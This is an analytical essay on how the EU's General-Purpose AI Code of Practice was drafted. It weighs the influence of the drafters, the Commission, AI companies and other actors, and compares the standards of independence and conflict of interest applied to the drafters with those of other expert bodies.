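Several others could block or change what the drafters wrote, which limited how far the drafters could bias the Code. The fullest inside account comes from Alexander Peukert, the Frankfurt law professor who wrote the copyright rules with Céline Castets-Renard. He has since analysed the process as a legal scholar, and his university has published an article about his part in it.

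### Peukert's account

According to Peukert, the drafters led the meetings, condensed participants' submissions, and wrote the three drafts and the final text. They didn't need consensus, so in principle they could adopt rules that some or even most participants rejected, and he writes that they did. He knows of no other EU instrument short of legislation that independent experts drafted in this way. By contrast, European standards bodies have to seek consensus, and companies that write a code of conduct under EU data protection law keep control of the text even if they hire consultants.

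In its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the European AI Office asked participants to look for common ground and described this as essential for reaching consensus. But the call required the final text to reflect submissions only "as far as possible", and nobody formally voted on the text.

A small group wrote the text and could overrule almost everyone else in the meetings, which is consistent with the accusation. Peukert's description of the Commission's role counts against it. According to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated". The drafters coordinated every draft with the Commission's hierarchy before releasing it, and the hierarchy sometimes gave detailed comments. This coordination was the main reason the Code was two months late.

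The two descriptions are compatible if the drafters proposed the text and the Commission could block it. Peukert adds that the drafters did not always write what the Commission wanted, so they had some discretion. He also writes that the final text, published on 10 July 2025, already reflected the red lines of every key actor. He reasons that it could not otherwise have been signed and approved within three weeks. This is an inference from the timing, though Peukert was there.

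Peukert helped run the process as a co-chair, so he might want to present the result as legitimate or to share the blame for its weak points. But he also criticises the process, writing that haste can produce unclear rules and that nobody is clearly accountable for the outcome, because no single party controlled the drafting, the signing and the approval.

The bigger problem is that he worked on copyright. He says the working groups drifted apart, partly because the AI Office never appointed the coordinating chair it had planned, so he may know little about how the nine drafters of the Safety and Security chapter settled their list of risks. The Commission's established copyright department also helped advise his group. The Commission's expertise on systemic risk was probably mostly in the new AI Office, so the nine may have had more freedom than he did.

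### Who could change or stop the Code

| Who | What they could do to the text | Could they stop the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Write and revise every version | Only by failing to deliver it |
| AI Office and the rest of the Commission | Choose the drafters, give legal advice, comment before publication | Yes, by finding it inadequate |
| Providers | Comment in separate workshops and private meetings | Not formally, but they could refuse to sign |
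| AI Board | Comment on drafts and share in the final assessment | Probably, by finding it inadequate |
| European Parliament | Question the drafters and the Commission | No |
| Other participants | Comment in writing and at large meetings | No |

The AI Office had influence over the text before drafting began. It chose the thirteen drafters, wrote the questions for the first public consultation and designed the drafting rounds. Its call also gave it a role in drawing up the list of risks, which is what critics complain about. Samwald's working group was to work out the list "based on a proposal by the AI Office". It isn't public whether the AI Office made such a proposal or how closely the drafters followed it.

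The first draft may have contained officials' ideas as well as the drafters' own. The drafters also had 427 responses to the consultation and had already met the providers at a workshop on 23 October 2024. The first draft is therefore a less reliable guide to what the drafters wanted than its early date suggests. This equally weakens the defence that they put discrimination on the list of their own accord and any charge based on what else they put there.

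Later, the AI Office gave legal advice and the Commission cleared each draft. This review would have been a poor check if the officials involved shared the drafters' outlook. Luca Bertuzzi's 2026 comment about links between the AI Office's safety unit and effective altruism, if correct, makes a shared outlook more plausible. But it is not known which officials reviewed the Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission's hierarchy extends well above that unit.

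The people at the top of that hierarchy wanted lighter rules. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the Code as caught between a law from the Commission's previous term and a new term devoted to simplification and competitiveness. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the third draft. In April 2025, the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. This pressure was against burdens on companies, whichever risk the burdens concerned, and none of it was for giving catastrophic risks more attention.

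The drafters also had no say over which companies the chapter would cover. They could only ask the Commission to keep the number small, as they did in the July statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They also used the statement to ask for a whistleblower reporting channel, a unit to follow frontier AI developments, and a safety unit of 100 people. They probably would not have needed to publish these requests if they had firm control over EU policy.

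### The providers' access

The main rival explanation is that AI companies had the most influence. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (April 2025), makes this case from insider interviews and from lobbying papers, some of them confidential. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, and several of their sources are anonymous.

They report that providers had their own workshops with the drafters, and that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions in advance through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19,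 a rights organisation, said the organisers told those present that only minor changes were still possible.

The public learned little about the providers' workshops. The European Commission held them under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share minutes with all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it had not done so by the following April.

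Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but nobody was voting, so numbers mattered much less than time with the drafters.

Kroet's Euronews article, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, includes the Commission's reply. Spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That seems wrong, because one of the channels was open only to providers. Peukert offers a better defence. He argues that the Act itself gives providers a larger part in drawing up a code than other participants, and that they have to follow the rules and know the technology best. He also writes that the drafters were free to meet anyone else who asked.

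Access alone doesn't show influence. The investigation's strongest evidence is that Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional risks shortly before the third draft did so. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, or that both copied from a trade association. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies got what they wanted. The drafters' narrow reading of the Act could also explain the change, but no one has produced evidence this strong of influence by an organisation linked to effective altruism.

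The companies did not get everything they wanted. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in Germany's lobby register, welcomed several improvements but complained that some provisions were still too complex or went beyond the Act. The third draft's stricter rule on outside testing suggests that the drafters could still resist providers.

The last round seems to have gone worse for them. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior Commission post that year, so he may well have had good sources, but the article does not name any. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 9 July that MEPs from several parties were protesting against the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and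 against weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks.

It isn't known who asked for these late changes. They would have suited the companies, and drafters who wanted strict control of catastrophic risks probably would not have sought them. Safety researchers have long wanted companies to publish more about how they test their models.

Several of those who complained about access came from organisations that work on such risks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's approach disproportionately benefited large technology firms. Amin Oueslati, Nemitz's co-author, worked at The Future Society. Lobbyists often play down their own influence, but both described a process that gave someone else the advantage.

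### Governments and Parliament

The AI Board, on which the member states sit, seems to have made very little use of its role in the final assessment. Peukert describes it as largely an adviser, or even an observer. Its steering group on general-purpose AI first met in late November 2024, after the first draft was published.

The European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) records that on 24 March members welcomed the recent changes in the third draft, and several asked for more consultation of the member states. The drafters had taken discrimination off the list 13 days earlier. The minutes mention no objection to that, but they rarely give individual positions, so a country might still have raised one. Governments saw the text again in the last week of June, when Peukert discussed the "final version" with Germany, Italy and Finland.

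Parliament had no formal role in approving the Code, but its members met the drafters in every round. The letter that Benifei and other negotiators sent in March probably helped bring rights back into the final text. The Commission will need Parliament's votes for other laws, and it would have been awkward to publish a Code that the Act's own negotiators called a misreading. This influence works slowly and depends on publicity, so it was of little use against changes made in the last days.

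### How much room the drafters had

Suppose a rule's strictness ranges from 0 to 10. The drafters want 8, the Commission will publish nothing above 6, and the main providers will sign nothing above 5. If the Commission needs the signatures, the rule ends up at about 5. But if the drafters want only 3, it will probably stay at 3, since neither the Commission nor the providers have a reason to raise it. Drafters in this position have much more power to leave out a strict rule than to impose one.

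The same reasoning applies to the choice of risks. Nobody who could stop the Code is known to have opposed listing weapons or cyber attacks, so drafters who cared most about those dangers could put them first. Rights groups and MEPs objected to the ranking but could not block the text. Drafters who cared most about discrimination would have had to hold out against Google and Microsoft, and perhaps the Commission's lawyers.

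A tilt towards catastrophic risks was thus the easy outcome, and the drafters did not need unusual power to produce it. Critics don't have to show that a faction overpowered the Commission and the industry, because going along with them would have been enough. But drafters with no particular convictions could have ended up with the same list by choosing what met the least opposition.

The Copyright chapter allows a rough comparison, because the two people who wrote it went through the same process with many of the same companies, and nobody accuses them of effective altruism. Their text also softened. Corporate Europe Observatory found that between the second and third drafts, a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable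 efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

Pressure from the companies and the Commission could therefore weaken a text whatever its drafters believed. But the pressure was probably stronger on copyright. A staff member at a non-profit working on AI governance told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. If so, the nine drafters of the Safety and Security chapter faced less pressure, and more of what they wrote would have been their own choice.

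Thirteen other drafters, with more specialists in discrimination among them, might well have defended its place on the list in March. They might have won, since the actual drafters won on outside testing, but they might also have lost that place in June, when fewer people were watching. The drafters' identity probably mattered for some provisions, within limits that others set.

### Who signed and who refused

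The European Commission adds signatories to its list as it confirms them, so the number depends on the date. Goethe University gives 26 for the beginning of August 2025, and a later version of the list has 28 full signatories. Many are small firms that the Safety and Security chapter does not affect. The signatures that matter for that chapter come from the few companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

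The prospect of these signatures gave companies influence over the text long before they signed. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in March 2025 that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether large technology firms signed it, and that this let those firms weaken it by threatening not to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the Code would be "a joke".

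The Commission could also threaten to write common rules if the Code failed. Those rules might have been stricter and would have applied to everyone. Peukert likens this power to a sword of Damocles. The threat was less convincing in 2025 than it might have been earlier, because the Commission was promising simpler rules and had little time before August.

Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign the Code, although Corporate Europe Observatory describes its chief lobbyist's position as a refusal unless the Code changed significantly. In July, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, confirmed the decision, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Such an early refusal is weak evidence about the final wording, and Kaplan objected to the Code as a whole, not to its emphasis on catastrophic risks.

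xAI's choice is more interesting, since it accepted only the chapter that critics associate with effective altruism. Its owner, Elon Musk, has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. One could take the signature as a sign of sympathy with the chapter's aims. But xAI also called the copyright rules an overreach, and a company that simply wanted to avoid the most expensive commitments might have signed the same chapter.

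The signatures are evidence against one version of the accusation, that an ideological minority forced alarmist rules on an unwilling industry. Google's is the strongest evidence, because Google had lobbied against compulsory outside assessment and still signed a Code that contained it. The company either found the final wording tolerable or thought the alternative was worse. Anthropic's signature is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had already written its own safety framework and some of its early investors shared the concern about catastrophic risk.

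Another version of the claim is that the drafters and the leading companies already agreed that weapons and loss of control were the risks to watch. If so, the companies would have found the chapter easy to sign. But they would also have found it easy to sign if the drafters had no agenda and had merely written down what companies were already doing. The signatures therefore show that companies could accept the text, but not why the drafters wrote it.

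### Why inside evidence is scarce

Peukert writes that all the drafters had to sign a confidentiality declaration. It forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after the Code's publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. The AI Office therefore decides who may speak about a process in which its role is disputed. Drafters may be silent about the accusation because they have nothing to say or because they are not allowed to speak, so silence should not count for or against anyone.

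The declaration is hard to reconcile with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in which the drafters had written that they wanted the process to be "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". They publicly explained many of their changes, but not what happened between drafts, including what the AI Office advised and what they disagreed about among themselves.

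Peukert published a record of his meetings. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025, including talks and conferences. He met OpenAI twice, and Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba at least once each. He also met rightsholders such as Getty Images and the German press agency. The AI Office encouraged such private meetings, and he kept the list because he saw a risk of undue influence and reputational damage.

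None of the other twelve drafters is known to have published a similar list. There seems to have been no rule requiring one, so this is no sign of concealment. But lists from the nine drafters of the Safety and Security chapter would be among the best evidence on this subject, because they would show how often each drafter met the Future of Life Institute or Open Philanthropy, and how often Google or ARTICLE 19. Lists like Peukert's would still leave out what was said, since they give only the date, place, participants and topic of each meeting.

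Some of the missing evidence is in the Commission's files, which a researcher requested in December 2025 under the EU's rules on access to documents. The files include 354 responses to the first draft and minutes of workshops. They also include comments that participants sent to the working group on risk assessment, about 150 on the second draft and 107 on the third. In February 2026 the Commission asked the researcher to narrow the request to 15 documents, and it later sent 17 files. The full set of comments could show who asked for discrimination to be removed from the list, and whether any organisation funded by catastrophic-risk donors requested wording that the drafters then adopted.

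## By what standard the drafters counted as independent

The AI Office required the drafters to have no interest, financial or otherwise, that could affect their independence. It did not say from whom they had to be independent or which interests would disqualify a candidate, and the drafters' declarations do not seem to be public. The Commission's description of them as "independent experts" therefore does not settle whether a grant to an employer, or a strong belief about AI risk, should have counted against a candidate. Comparable bodies have more detailed rules, most of which would require an expert to disclose such a grant but would not disqualify them for it.

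### What candidates had to show

In its 2024 call, the European AI Office set three criteria for chairs and vice-chairs. Candidates had to know the subject, which they could show through publications, academic posts or research projects. They had to be able to condense comments from many parties, moderate large discussions and give up time every week from September to April. They also had to be independent, with "no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their impartiality.

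"Other interest" is broad enough to cover a conviction, a career or a circle of colleagues. A strict reading would exclude nearly every specialist, since anyone who has argued for a particular kind of AI rule has some reputation at stake. The AI Office can't have meant it that strictly, because it also told candidates to declare any "direct or indirect interests" in the drafting, which would have little point if every interest disqualified them. Officials presumably read the declarations and decided case by case, but they have not published how they decided.

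An Open Philanthropy grant to a candidate's employer looks like an indirect interest. If so, Markus Anderljung of GovAI should have declared his employer's funding, and the AI Office would have known about it when it appointed him. Outsiders can't check whether he declared it. The call said only that appointees' declarations and CVs "might" be published. The short profiles that the Commission published, which IEU Monitoring reposted, list posts and achievements but not interests.

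The call also refers to "academics or other independent experts", which suggests that an academic post makes someone independent. That standard would put a professor whose laboratory relies on company money in the same category as one who relies on public grants.

The AI Office did not pay the drafters. This avoided one kind of dependence, since nobody could say the Commission was paying them to write what it wanted. But someone else, usually an employer, had to fund months of intensive work. This made the drafters' other sources of income more important, and the AI Office told the public nothing about them.

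### What the drafts claimed

The drafters described their selection in the opening statement of each draft. In the first, from November 2024, they wrote that the AI Office had chosen them for "expertise, experience, independence" and diversity. In the second, five weeks later, they added "(including absence of financial interests)" after "independence", and they kept that phrase in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

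The call ruled out financial or "other" interests that could affect a person's independence. The drafters went further on financial interests, writing that they had none at all, but they did not mention other interests. The word "including" leaves room for those, so the drafters didn't deny having strong views or professional ties.

Whether the gloss is true depends on what counts as a financial interest. If the term means shares in AI companies or consulting fees from them, nothing known about the thirteen drafters contradicts the gloss, though only their declarations could confirm it. If the term also covers grants to a drafter's employer or own project, the gloss is hard to reconcile with GovAI's funding or with the money Yoshua Bengio raised for LawZero. The narrower meaning is the usual one, and probably the one the drafters had in mind.

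Nobody has explained why they added the words. Participants had sent in 354 responses to the first draft by then, and some may have asked about company money. Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer had raised that worry in August, and the added words address it better than they address a complaint about effective altruism.

### Stricter rules for similar work

The AI Act already set a stricter standard when the AI Office wrote its call. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on enforcement. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, panel members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must also have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

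The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires panel members to be independent of providers of AI systems and general-purpose AI models. During their term they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their impartiality. A foundation is not a provider, so its grant to an expert's employer does not disqualify the expert. The Commission adopted this regulation four days before the third draft of the Code came out, so for a while the AI Office worked with two standards of independence.

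The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) still requires experts to declare grants from foundations. One of its eight questions asks whether the expert, "or the research entity to which you belong", has received support in the past five years from any organisation with an interest in the field, expressly including non-profits. An expert at GovAI would therefore have to declare its grants from Open Philanthropy.

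The form covers experts' convictions only indirectly, through what they have done in public. Experts state whether they have held a post, paid or unpaid, in which they represented interests or "defended an opinion" in the field. Daniel Privitera's work as a registered lobbyist for the KIRA Center would count. Marietje Schaake's newspaper column and her seats on non-profit boards might count too, so the question would apply equally to a critic of technology companies and to someone worried about extinction.

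That may be as far as a public authority can go. EU data protection law generally forbids EU institutions to process data revealing a person's philosophical beliefs, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Whether effective altruism is a philosophical belief in the legal sense is debatable, but asking candidates on a form if they belong to the movement would invite a legal challenge. Candidates could also easily evade the question, because many people share the movement's ideas but reject the name.

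Under the panel's guidance, officials decide whether a declared interest is a conflict by considering whether it could compromise the person's independence, or could reasonably appear to. If they find a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them away from certain opinions or votes. Restrictions would have suited the Code, because a drafter with a stake in one provision could have left it to colleagues and worked on the rest.

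The AI Office had some excuse for a looser standard, since it had only four weeks to recruit, the Act set the deadline, and the drafters were writing a voluntary document. But the panel's opinions aren't binding either, and an official could have published the thirteen forms in an afternoon.

The Commission's general 2016 rules for expert groups lead to much the same result. Experts appointed in a personal capacity must act in the public interest and declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The panel's form seems to be adapted from the one for expert groups, since its guidance still refers in one place to "the expert group or sub-group in question". Under the 2016 rules, officials should also aim for a balance of know-how and areas of interest when they put a group together. The 2024 call does not mention these rules, and the AI Office did not present the thirteen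 as an expert group.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer authors assess climate science for governments, separates bias from conflict of interest. Its 2011 policy defines bias as a strongly held point of view, which the IPCC addresses by choosing author teams whose members have different perspectives. A conflict of interest is a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Authors must disclose significant and relevant interests, which can include research money from companies and seats on the boards of advocacy groups.

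| Rules | Foundation grant to the expert's employer | Strong prior view |
|---|---|---|
| Code drafters, 2024 | Probably declarable as an indirect interest; no stated threshold for exclusion | Possibly an "other interest"; no guidance |
| AI Act scientific panel | Declarable and public; no automatic bar | No bar; positions defended in a post are declarable and public |
| Commission expert groups | As for the panel | As for the panel, with balance as a further aim |
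| IPCC | Declarable if significant and relevant | Not a conflict; the remedy is an author team with different views |

None of these rules would automatically have excluded a drafter for a foundation's grant or a belief about catastrophic risk. The AI Office's call differs from the others mainly in that it did not guarantee publication or aim to balance opinions. In its notice, the Commission praised the mix of computer science, governance and law but did not mention a mix of views on which risks matter most. Nine people who agreed on every important question could have met all the published criteria for writing the Safety and Security chapter.

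### Whether a conviction is a conflict of interest

Medical researchers have argued for longer than AI researchers about whether someone's past research can compromise their independence. A cardiologist who helps write treatment guidelines may have taken fees from a drug company, and may also have spent twenty years showing that the company's drug works. Most agree that the fees are a problem, but they disagree about whether the research is one too.

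Gordon Guyatt and colleagues proposed in 2010 to treat intellectual conflicts of interest like financial ones. For a set of American guidelines on preventing blood clots, they put a specialist in research methods in charge of each chapter. Experts with an important conflict could contribute knowledge but could not help decide the recommendations it affected. Having written one of the original studies behind a recommendation could count as an intellectual conflict. John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski made a weaker proposal in 2018, that nutrition researchers disclose their advocacy and, where relevant, their own diets, so that readers could take these into account.

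The case for such rules is that people defend positions for reasons other than money. Someone who has warned about a danger for years would find it embarrassing to conclude that it was small, and might lose friends and invitations too. A network can make this worse, because colleagues who share an assumption have no reason to question it. Someone influenced in this way may be honest and not notice it. Susan Norris and colleagues found some evidence of the effect when they compared a dozen guidelines on mammograms for women in their forties. The guidelines that favoured routine screening tended to have lead authors who had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease. The sample is small, though, and these authors may have favoured screening because they knew more about it.

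Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued the opposite in PLOS Biology in 2016, writing that having a non-financial interest is not a conflict of interest. Everyone has beliefs, experiences and commitments, they pointed out, and a researcher can't give these up like a consulting contract. Expertise consists partly of having reached conclusions, so a rule that treats conclusions as conflicts will exclude the people who know most, or those among them whose views someone dislikes. Bero and Grundy also feared that the broader definition would make the rules on financial conflicts less clear, because if everyone has a conflict, an expert on a company's payroll is no worse than the rest.

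They could point to much stronger evidence about money. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. No comparable body of evidence exists for convictions, partly because they are hard to measure. This difference in evidence supports stricter rules for money, though it doesn't show that convictions are harmless.

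The two sides are closer on remedies than on definitions. Bero and Grundy still wanted institutions to address beliefs, but by other means, such as including people with different perspectives, which is also the IPCC's answer. The main disagreement is about exclusion, and there Bero and Grundy have the better argument in the case of the Code. Guyatt's method needs neutral methodologists who can judge the evidence without having produced it. Medicine has such people, but in 2024 the study of risks from the most advanced AI models had few established methods and hardly anyone who knew the field without having taken a position in it.

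But the case for balance is stronger if exclusion is impractical. It is also stronger for a rule than for a scientific finding, because a biased code affects companies until someone revises it, while other researchers can repeat a biased study. Choosing which risks to list is partly a judgement about what matters, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority over that.

### Anderljung and an industry-funded professor

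Anderljung, for example, worked for an institute that probably got most of its money from donors concerned with catastrophic risk. In 2023 he was the lead author of a paper arguing that outsiders should scrutinise the most advanced models, and he then became vice-chair of the working group whose subjects included outside assessment. He can be compared with a hypothetical professor of computer science. Google pays for half of her laboratory through a contract with her university, but she owns no shares, takes no consulting fees and has never said which AI risks worry her most.

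Both would have had something to declare under the 2024 call, though the professor's funding is closer to what most people would call a financial interest. Under the panel's rules she might still be eligible, because Google's contract is with the university, not her. A paid advisory role at Google would probably rule her out. Both would have to list their funders, and officials would then decide whether they were eligible.

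Under Guyatt's method, both Anderljung and the professor could advise on the rule about outside assessment, but neither could decide it. The IPCC would treat Anderljung's 2023 paper as expressing a point of view and look for a colleague with a different one, while the professor would have to disclose the money from Google. Bero and Grundy's distinction also supports treating Anderljung's opinions this way.

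It is less clear what their distinction implies for his salary. An employee of a donor-funded institute has the same reason as the professor to keep the funder happy, but the funders' interests differ. Google would save money under a weaker rule, so the direction of its pressure is predictable. A foundation has no product to sell, and although Open Philanthropy's main funder had invested in Anthropic, it isn't obvious which rules would have helped that investment. Critics could still treat the grants as a conflict without winning the argument about intellectual interests, by saying that dependence on any funder with a policy agenda is a financial interest. They would then have to apply this to rights organisations as well, many of which depend on foundation grants.

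Replacing Anderljung with the professor might have changed the rule on outside assessment, which Google opposed. It might not have changed the list of risks, because Google asked the drafters to make discrimination an optional item on that list, and the professor would have had a financial reason to agree.

### The complaint about the consultancies

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl applied a financial test in their June 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two organisations alleged that the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules. The reported allegation does not cover the third contractor, the think tank CEPS.

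Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to the Accenture group, which earns a good deal from selling generative AI services. The Commission had stated in its tender that contractors "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that could harm their work. The complainants argued that the Commission should have rejected firms with such interests.

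The consultancies did not write the Code. The 2024 call described their work as logistical and administrative, but gave "consolidating inputs" as an example, and whoever condenses hundreds of comments has some influence over which ones the drafters notice. The complaint would be stronger with an example of a comment that was left out, but the published reports contain none.

In two earlier cases involving such contracts, critics did not have to prove that anyone had slanted the work. In 2020 the Ombudsman looked at a study on environmental and social factors in bank supervision that the Commission had hired the asset manager BlackRock to do. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reported that she found the Commission had not done enough to rule out legitimate doubts about a conflict of interest. A 2023 inquiry by the Ombudsman concerned a study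 on competition policy by a consultancy whose clients had an interest in the subject. The Commission ended that contract because people might have seen the result as biased.

No decision on the 2025 complaint seems to be public. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that, according to the complainants, the Commission had not responded to their original criticism in April. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* described three open inquiries on AI in the spring of 2026. None was about the consultancies, though one concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, including on reporting energy use. The Ombudsman may have closed the complaint about the consultancies, declined to open an inquiry or dealt with it quietly. Her findings aren't binding in any case, and the drafters delivered the Code five weeks after the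 complaint.

The tender rule applied to paid contractors, so it presumably did not cover the thirteen unpaid drafters. A similar complaint about the drafters would have had to rely on the call's vaguer wording. It would also have been harder to make, because their declarations were in the AI Office's files, whereas Wavestone had publicized its partnership with Microsoft.

### Later appointments

The Commission named the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 members include four of the Code's drafters: Anderljung, Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard. The Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations of interests in one file. Anderljung and Bengio, the two drafters with documented support from catastrophic-risk donors, have therefore passed a second selection under stricter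 disclosure rules. This is some evidence that their ties would not have disqualified them in 2024, though the same AI Office was involved in both selections and may have overlooked the same problems.

The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (University of Cambridge, *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*) and was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Moës had led The Future Society, one of the policy organisations that criticised the third draft. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, announced that its researcher Mantas Mazeika had also joined. The Commission evidently considers a career in AI safety organisations compatible with independence,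 but Nitarshan Rajkumar could not have sat on the panel while he worked for Anthropic.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum represents outside interests, so its co-chairs are expected to balance each other rather than be neutral. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forum's members elected one co-chair from the Portuguese company Starkdata to represent commercial views and one from CDT Europe to represent non-commercial views.

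The AI Office has been slower to change its practice for codes. When it recruited chairs in 2025 for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, it again said only that their declarations "may be made public", according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*. Financial ties to companies also remain the usual ground for formal challenges. In September 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI. Campaigners object to his board seats and his shares in AI companies, which they value at millions of euros, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*.
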